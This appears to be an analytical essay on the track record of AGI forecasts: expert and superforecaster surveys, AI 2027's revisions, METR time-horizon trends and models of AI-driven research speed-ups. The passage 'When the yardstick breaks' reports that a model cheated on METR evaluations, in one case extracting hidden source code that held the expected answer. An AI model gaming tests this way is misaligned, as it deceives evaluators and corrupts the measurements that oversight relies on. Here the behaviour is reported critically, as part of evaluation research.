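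The wording of the question matters even more. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the median answer was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the latest round. The gap between the forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" has shrunk from more than a century to 56 years, but it is still hard to explain, since an occupation is a set of tasks. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, points to another oddity. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, but the same survey put the chance of machines doing every task, including AI research, at 50% by 2047.

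The surveys also ask about smaller milestones, such as writing simple Python code. In 2022, the researchers expected AI to be able to do this in about 2027. A year later, they said 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI could arguably do it in 2023 and definitely by 2024, so the 2022 forecast was at least three years too late.

### A tournament between experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked on their forecasts for four months, partly in teams. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for well-argued explanations. Some outcomes won't be known until 2100, so on long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

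One question asked when "advanced AI" would arrive, meaning a single system that could pass several tests, such as fooling determined judges in a two-hour conversation and learning a difficult Atari game from 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, though only nine of the experts who answered specialised in AI. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%. Discussion had brought the superforecasters closer to agreement, which would help only if they were converging on the right date.

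Some of the answers also contradicted one another. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second chance can't be smaller than the first, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100. Experts as a whole made the same mistake, giving 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100. Even people with excellent records of forecasting elections and wars seem to find it hard to estimate small probabilities of unfamiliar events.

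By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
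| Its score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than AI made, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and one in 500 by the experts'. But the same advances in language models led to all four, so it is fairer to treat the errors as one large misjudgement of how fast those models would improve.

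The experts may have done better partly because they are generally optimistic about technology. On climate questions, the specialists were again more optimistic than the superforecasters, but this time their optimism made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. The specialists also predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

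Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Those assumptions suit many of the questions, which were about rare events that didn't happen or numbers that moved slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. The median may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

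### Expectations in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists predicted AI's time horizon on software tasks, at an 80% success rate, by the end of the year. The record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

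On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly reached the other two forecasts.

The median expert forecast growth from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December, which means doubling about every seven months. In early April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months. At that pace, the 80% horizon would reach about six hours by December, so a panellist who extended the recent trend would have given a much higher forecast than the median. But time horizons jump when a new model comes out, so one early jump doesn't prove that the faster rate will last all year.

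The same panel was 80% confident that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. If the members do agree by then, the experts' median year for it is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts', though the definitions were different. Over nine months, the superforecasters also raised their rating of how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale, by about twice as much as the experts did. Superforecasters seem to have started with less accurate views on AI than the experts and then corrected them faster.

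Forecasts on the platform Metaculus have moved both earlier and later. In 2020 the median forecast for AGI was 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. By October 2022 it was 2040, and by early 2025 it was about 2031. Over the following year the median rose to 2033, even though AI's benchmark scores kept improving. For a less demanding "weak" AGI, the median forecast was 2028 in October 2022, and in July 2026 it was August 2028.

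Forecasters who move their AGI date later while benchmark scores are rising aren't necessarily mistaken. Metaculus' main definition of AGI includes handling physical objects, and robots have improved more slowly than language models. A forecaster could be impressed by AI's mathematics and still push the date back because of slow progress in robotics. 80,000 Hours argues that the definition is also too easy in some ways, since a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote office jobs. Metaculus might therefore declare AGI too late for some purposes and too early for others.

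### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* makes unusually many checkable predictions, and its forecasters have published their own grades for them. By the time they published it, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had moved his median date for the start of very rapid self-improvement from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained in April 2025 that he had made this change since the previous summer and still considered 2027 the single most likely year.

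One early prediction in the AI 2027 scenario was close. It said AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that the best model it found scored 80% in August and 82% at the end of September.

Overall, however, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take about 37 months. Part of the shortfall arose because the AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. It later explained that it hadn't yet known about a METR experiment in which AI tools had slowed programmers down. But in a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, a member of the project said that AI companies' revenue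 was ahead of the scenario.

By then, AI Futures Project had released its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. The press reported this as a retreat. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave the new forecast as autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

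In April 2026, about three months after the move to later dates, Kokotajlo brought his median forecast for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Most of the reasons he and his colleagues gave were new measurements, but one was a judgement. He had assumed that AI would need to handle tasks lasting three years before it could replace a company's programmers, and he cut this to one year because a new Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

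In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later they changed their minds again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, a speedup that large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

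All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work down. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human researchers in the world. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

After 19 months, the forecasters are back at roughly the year they started with, but this doesn't vindicate them yet. METR's estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times for Anthropic's total speed-up, and Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote quickly and may have made errors. The comparison with the scenario also changed from many quantities in 2025 (the 65% figure) to only one in late 2026 (the five-month lead). The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that earlier dates are reasonable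 but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks that many of the revisions only make up for a failure to react to earlier evidence.

Forecasters should respond to evidence, and this group had promised to revise in both directions, so the repeated changes are not in themselves a fault. But three large revisions in a year show how weakly the evidence constrains the date. Anyone who made a ten-year plan around the group's January 2026 forecast would have had to rewrite it by November.

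### What people have forecast well, and what they haven't

The table sets out the main forecasts. "Too fast" means that the forecaster expected more progress than AI made.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer passes for human with 30% of judges by 2000 (Turing) | 1950 | Not achieved by 2000 | Too fast |
| AI is just around the corner (Darrach) | 1970 | No human-level AI for decades | Too fast |
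| AI writes simple Python code in about 2027 (AI Impacts survey) | 2022 | Achieved by 2024 at the latest | Too slow |
| 2.3% (superforecasters) or 8.6% (AI experts) for Olympiad gold | 2022 | Achieved in July 2025 | Too slow |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | 80% in August, 82% in late September | Slightly too fast |
| Pace of measurable progress during 2025 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Too fast |
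| AI companies' revenue (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | Ahead of the prediction | Too slow |
| AGI in about 2031 (Metaculus) | Early 2025 | Median moved to 2033 within a year | Not yet known |
| 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 (expert panel) | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too slow |
| Under 4% that AI speeds up AI progress 1.7 times by November (AI Futures Project) | August 2026 | METR's estimate implies 1.7 times | Too slow, if METR is right |

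These errors don't consistently lean in one direction. A reader of Armstrong and Sotala in 2012 could have concluded that AI forecasts are too optimistic and that their predicted dates should be moved later. Applying that rule to the 2022 forecasts would have given even worse results than the superforecasters got. Concluding from 2022 that dates should be moved earlier would then have made *AI 2027* less accurate about 2025.

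Forecasters have done fairly well when they extended a steady trend by a year or less. Epoch AI's capability trend, for example, came within about a point of the best score in September 2026. The *AI 2027* prediction for SWE-bench Verified was only a few points too high. The expert panel forecast time horizons poorly, but this may still support extending trends, since its members predicted slower growth than the recent trend.

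They have done much worse at predicting benchmark scores two or three years ahead and the dates of particular achievements, such as the Olympiad gold medal. They have also done badly at estimating how much AI speeds up AI research. Early estimates erred in one direction and the latest, if METR is right, in the other. The size of this speedup matters more to the superintelligence scenario than any benchmark score.

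Nobody can check forecasts of when AGI will arrive until it does. For now, they have to be judged by how much forecasters disagree, how often they revise their forecasts, and whether their answers are consistent. The record is poor on all three counts. This should make people less confident in any single year, but it gives no reason to prefer a late date to an early one.

### Whether AI systems forecast better

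Companies now sell AI forecasters, which are general AI models with software that guides them through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from mid-2026, describes a trial in which Scott Alexander asked how likely it was that respiratory infections such as colds would fall by half by 2040. One system's forecast took five minutes of reading, cost $8 and came out at 7%. A competitor gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong, and nobody will know until 2040.

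Competitions give better evidence. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about 50 questions on events such as elections, people took the top two places and an AI from Preseen came third. Partway through the summer contest, Preseen's AI had fallen to about 40th, which shows how much luck affects a single tournament. On Metaculus' scale, the best AI systems should have scored about 31 by July 2026 and the top professionals 36. The AI scores were rising by 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would catch up in about six months. Alexander concludes that the best people and the best machines are too close to rank, with machines perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

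He expects the trend to show within a year or two whether AI can go far beyond the best people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do so at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens depends on chance. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* agrees with them about forecasting but not about AI in general. Its author once helped compare prediction markets with opinion polls and very simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues, and the markets won by only a tiny margin. If most events are nearly as unpredictable as next month's weather, even a brilliant forecaster can do only slightly better than a simple rule. A limit on forecasting would then be weak evidence about whether AI can far surpass people at programming or mathematics.

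Matching human forecasters on elections and wars doesn't show that AI systems can forecast AI. Human superforecasters also had outstanding records on such questions, but they did worse than the AI experts on the tournament's AI questions. Alexander faced this problem when he asked the two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He has supporters working for such a treaty, and he decided the question was too different from those the systems had proved themselves on. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected their advice the first time it seriously challenged his views.

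A fairer test would be to ask AI forecasters to predict next year's benchmark scores and time horizons, then compare their predictions with the expert panel's and with a simple extension of the trend.

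## Why the path to AGI is hard to forecast

Even a better forecaster, human or AI, would have to decide what counts as AGI, and that choice alone can change the predicted arrival date by decades.

### How the wording moves the date

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task long before they could take over every occupation. The dates by which they gave each a 50% chance were 69 years apart, and the dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. Both questions asked what would be feasible, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap.

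80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have been thinking of a few occupations, such as the priesthood, that people would keep for themselves even if machines could do every task. That's reasonable, but AI Impacts didn't ask which occupations people would keep. If many respondents answered a slightly different question, the median partly reflects how they interpreted the survey's wording.

If AGI means AI that can do every task, its arrival date also depends on the hardest task. Suppose AI masters 95% of tasks by 2032 and the last 5%, which require fine hand control, by 2065. Someone who defines AGI by "most tasks" will say it arrived before 2032, while someone who defines it by "every task" will say 2065, even though they agree about what happened.

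The median of 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel depends on a similarly demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A single occupation where AI lags could therefore delay the date. The experts' forecast spans a wide range, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Those dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is only about 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This is rough, because the two medians needn't come from the same people.)

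The panel still expects substantial AI progress before 2050. Its median expert gives a 50% chance that AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and its median superforecaster gives the same chance by 2028. A planner who heard only "AGI in 2050" would badly misjudge what the panel expects in the next few years.

Wording doesn't explain all the disagreement. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters on Metaculus in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, while superforecasters using the same definition in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

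### No theory connects computing power with ability

AI researchers cannot calculate how much computing power AGI needs the way an engineer can calculate how much steel a bridge needs before anyone builds it. They can predict a model's average error from its size and training data, but as the emergence dispute showed, that error is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using "biological anchors". Her low anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a person reaches the age of 30 or so in 10^9 seconds, the total is about 10^24 operations. Her high anchor was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution on the way to producing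 humans, which she put at about 10^41 operations. She spread most of her probability over estimates between the two, and her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

The two ends differ by 17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10^17. How many years that amounts to depends on how fast the available computation grows:

years of uncertainty = orders of magnitude of uncertainty / orders of magnitude gained per year.

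In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect estimates of this growth. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. Together these give roughly 13-fold growth, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, a year. At that rate, 17 orders of magnitude correspond to about 15 years of growth. If the combined growth were only twofold a year, they would correspond to 56 years.

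Developers have trained models with far more than 10^24 operations, and none has transformed the economy, so the lowest figure in Cotra's range, to which she gave little weight, was too low. But this evidence doesn't help anyone choose between 10^28 and 10^38.

The growth rates are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year and another, covering the whole process of building a model, that they improve tenfold. Over five years, the first rate gives a 243-fold gain and the second a 100,000-fold gain. The estimates are uncertain partly because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers infer it from the improvement that growth in computing power can't explain, and companies have published little about the computing power behind their models since 2024.

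Some better algorithms may also work only on bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme equation, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power for training:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing. If real progress works even partly this way, a forecaster who treats algorithms and hardware as separate sources of progress will expect too much from algorithms once hardware growth slows.

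### Small differences in pace compound

A forecaster can avoid the missing theory by extending a trend in what AI already does. METR's time horizons are the obvious candidate. Suppose someone wants to know when AI will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours. The number of doublings still to come is

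log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days if the trend line starts with models from 2024, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 196 days if it starts in 2019. At those rates, 3.8 doublings would take 338, 498 and 745 days. The table shows the dates this would give, counting from February 2026, and the corresponding dates for longer tasks.

| Doubling time | A working month (3.8 doublings) | A working year, 2,000 hours (7.4 doublings) | Ten working years (10.7 doublings) |
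|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 | September 2028 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 | December 2029 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 | November 2031 |

All three lines fit the same set of measurements, but their forecasts differ by 13 months for month-long tasks and by more than three years for ten-year tasks.

The fits also predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction; METR first reported about 14.5 hours. In later fits, Metavert and a data dashboard by Dror Poleg both give a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, and Poleg gives 188 days for the whole series. At those rates, models would reach month-long tasks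 in June 2027 and January 2028, respectively, so the correction matters much less than the choice of starting year.

Which trend to extend depends on why progress sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, argues that the recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its computing increases the computing used for it 50-fold, but can't do that again without buying more chips. On this view, the 89-day trend partly reflects a one-time increase.

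Other forecasters have relied on the slower trend and underestimated progress. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her month-old forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. When she made them, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By February, Opus 4.6 had achieved almost half of that increase.

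Steady doubling is itself an assumption. The *AI 2027* forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. A computational physicist who writes as titotal worked out the consequences in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The time for all future doublings together is

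4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon makes no difference to that date, and neither does the horizon that AI needs to reach. On this curve an AI could start with tasks lasting a nanosecond and still be ready for tasks lasting a trillion years before the end of 2029. The 10% matters enormously, because 5% would move the date to 90 months and 15% would move it to 30. Yet the original model treated it as a fixed number and gave no reason for choosing it.

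Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters, accepted several of titotal's corrections and paid a $500 bounty for them. They dropped one of their arguments for the curve but kept the curve. They think very long tasks differ less from one another than short ones do, so going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks would be much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They also argued that a forecaster has to estimate important factors even without data on them, and invited critics to build a better model. Without the built-in acceleration, their model still gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman AI programmers by the end of 2027.

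*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* partly sides with Lifland and Kokotajlo, arguing that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. But a forecaster writing in *The practical value of flawed models* had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero when trying out the code, because the curve looked suspicious. Lifland and Kokotajlo are right that nobody can forecast AGI without judgement. But when two guessed numbers fix the date, the model's output mostly reflects the judgement of the people who chose them, and its many simulations add less support than they seem to.

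### When the yardstick breaks

Extending a trend also requires measurements that are comparable from year to year. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

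| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by the equivalent of almost 20 months of progress. Each rule is defensible but has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate what a model could do without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

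METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other test scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was probably sensible, but it means METR used the trend to interpret a measurement that should have tested the trend.

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes information between the model and the puzzle. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the second comes closer to showing what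 OpenAI's system can do at its best. Whether a forecast of when AI would "solve" ARC-AGI-3 was right could therefore depend on which harness counted.

Changing the test can also change the trend. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, and the doubling time since 2024 went from 109 days to 89. The old fit would have put month-long tasks in March 2027 instead of January 2027, even though the AI systems were the same.

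METR's measurements are weakest for long tasks, because these are expensive to create and time. METR had people complete only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take. *How to game the METR plot* adds that METR's older task set had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company could therefore improve its score by training on similar material, perhaps unintentionally.

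The resulting error bars are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5 the interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range equal to about nine months of progress at 131 days per doubling. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. Measurements like these can show a trend over several years, but not whether it changed in recent months.

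The forecast for month-long tasks is also hard to check, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If a model reached 167 hours in January 2027, METR would need a new set of tasks to measure it, and the new set might shift the trend again.

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not fully show how well AI can do a job. In a METR (2026) note, one of the researchers who devised the measure stresses that it describes how much human labour a task involves, not how long an AI can work independently. A horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work, would mean that AI succeeds half the time at well-specified software tasks that take a person that long. Programmers also spend part of their month finding out what the customer wants, and METR's tasks contain little of that.

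### When AI speeds up its own development

The trends above mostly record progress that people made. If AI does more of the research, the past pace may be a poor guide to the future one. A simple equation shows what is at stake. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, and suppose that

improvement per month = *k* × *A*^*E*,

where *k* is a constant and *E* measures the strength of the feedback. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *k* × *A*^(*E* − 1). If *E* is exactly 1, growth is steady. Above 1 each gain makes the next one come faster, and below 1 progress slows down unless people add more researchers or computers.

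Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If *E* = 1.2, each later doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and five doublings take just under four years. If *E* = 0.8, each takes 15% longer, and five take almost seven years. An *E* of about 1.15 would make each doubling 10% shorter than the last, as *AI 2027* assumed for time horizons. A forecaster would have to know *E* quite precisely to predict which of these will happen.

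Cunningham and colleagues split *E* into two parts. One is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. Past discoveries often make new ones harder, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The other is a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. In traditional industries *E* has been well below 1, and it is unclear whether the feedback loop will raise it enough in AI.

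They made a rough estimate using Epoch AI's capability index. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year, so they assumed that 1% more research effort eventually yields 1% better algorithms. They also found that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing power. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if one more index point raises research productivity by at least

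1 / 6.5 ≈ 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At the time, it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, or about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The gain would have had to be about ninefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger.

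That answer is sensitive to its assumptions. They used an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. With the tenfold estimate they also cite, each unit of research effort would have produced about twice as much progress, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% they calculate. Other adjustments go the opposite way. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would be only about 4% per point. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI programmers internally rose 100-fold in six months.

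On Anthropic's automation index, the share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in half a year, but this doesn't show how much faster research as a whole has become. Even if that 26% took no time, the remaining 74% would limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times, unless the freed staff moved to the remaining work. The trend is more informative than the current share, because if the share kept rising at that rate, there would soon be little left for people to do.

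Other evidence about AI's contribution is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of discovery. In a test of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more direct test, in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model after volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster. People needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement. The AI models made only small contributions, though each could spend up to $10,000.

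Acceleration could also begin and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose AI is good at making the low-level code that runs on chips more efficient, but that code already achieves 50% of the efficiency the chips allow. AI could then at most double the code's efficiency. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could also stop the acceleration. Acceleration might also stay within fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, while robots and hospital software improve no faster than before. AI research would then speed up without AGI appearing in the wider economy.

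In a note on an earlier version of the paper, METR (2026) adds that none of the evidence for these obstacles is overwhelming, so its researchers can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The evidence is weakest on how much a more capable AI speeds up algorithmic progress. METR also warns that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to full autonomy, so two forecasters can give the same date for it and expect very different events.

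Trend lines might not give a warning either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that measures how many further improvements each improvement leads to in the next development cycle. If the number were 1.1 and a cycle lasted six months, the effect of an improvement would grow by only 46% in two years, which would be easy to miss in measurements as noisy as METR's. The paper also notes that progress can be rapid without any self-amplification, for instance when companies buy more chips. So if METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing at about twice the historical rate holds, it is strong evidence that AI research has sped up, but weaker evidence that the speed-up will cause further speed-ups.

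### Money, politics and the forecasts themselves

Research also needs money and electricity. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, a run will cost $2.2 trillion after seven years and more than the whole world produces in a year after eleven. Growth in spending must slow long before then unless AI makes the economy much larger. The stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months, and no forecaster can be sure when factories, power grids or investors will stop supporting that rate of growth.

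If training compute grew twofold a year instead of four- to fivefold, with algorithms still improving threefold a year, a thousandfold combined gain would take about 3.9 years instead of 2.7. The delay would be longer if better algorithms need bigger computers.

Local politics already affects the supply of data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because residents opposed them. Projects cancelled over the last three years were worth $85 billion. Cunningham and colleagues also see the Trump administration's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos, which followed a more hands-off approach, as a reason to give political barriers more weight.

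Companies sometimes pause voluntarily. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. A two-week delay is only about a tenth of a 131-day doubling period. A decision not to release a finished model can mislead forecasters more. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If several companies did this, public test scores would level off while their internal systems kept improving.

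Forecasts influence some of these decisions. Jedlička draws on the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A forecast that AGI is near can likewise bring AGI closer, because investors who believe it pay for more chips and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues observe that AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations, not on current revenue. The heads of these companies, who in early 2025 were forecasting AGI within two to five years, therefore have a financial reason to give early dates, though they also know more than most people about what is coming.

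A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if governments leave AI companies alone and a 20% chance if they impose strict limits. If there is a 10% chance of strict limits, the right forecast is 47%. Now suppose publishing this figure alarms voters and raises the chance of strict limits to 40%. The right forecast falls to 38%, so the published figure is now too high because voters believed it. If AGI then fails to arrive by 2030, critics may call the forecaster an alarmist, and nobody will be able to show what would have happened without the warning.

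Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating their conditions. For example, "a 50% chance by 2030 if no government restricts training" remains a sensible claim after a government restricts training, although nobody can then check it. Weather forecasters don't need such conditions because their forecasts don't affect the weather.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Some of these difficulties grow faster than others as a forecast looks further ahead. Metavert gives a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days for the doubling time of METR's time horizon since 2023. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon after one year would be about 137 hours at the fastest rate in that interval and about 60 at the slowest. A company planning next year's products could work with that difference, a factor of 2.3. The difference grows to a factor of 12 after three years and 64 after five. The interval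 also assumes that the trend continues and the test keeps working, so the real uncertainty is larger.

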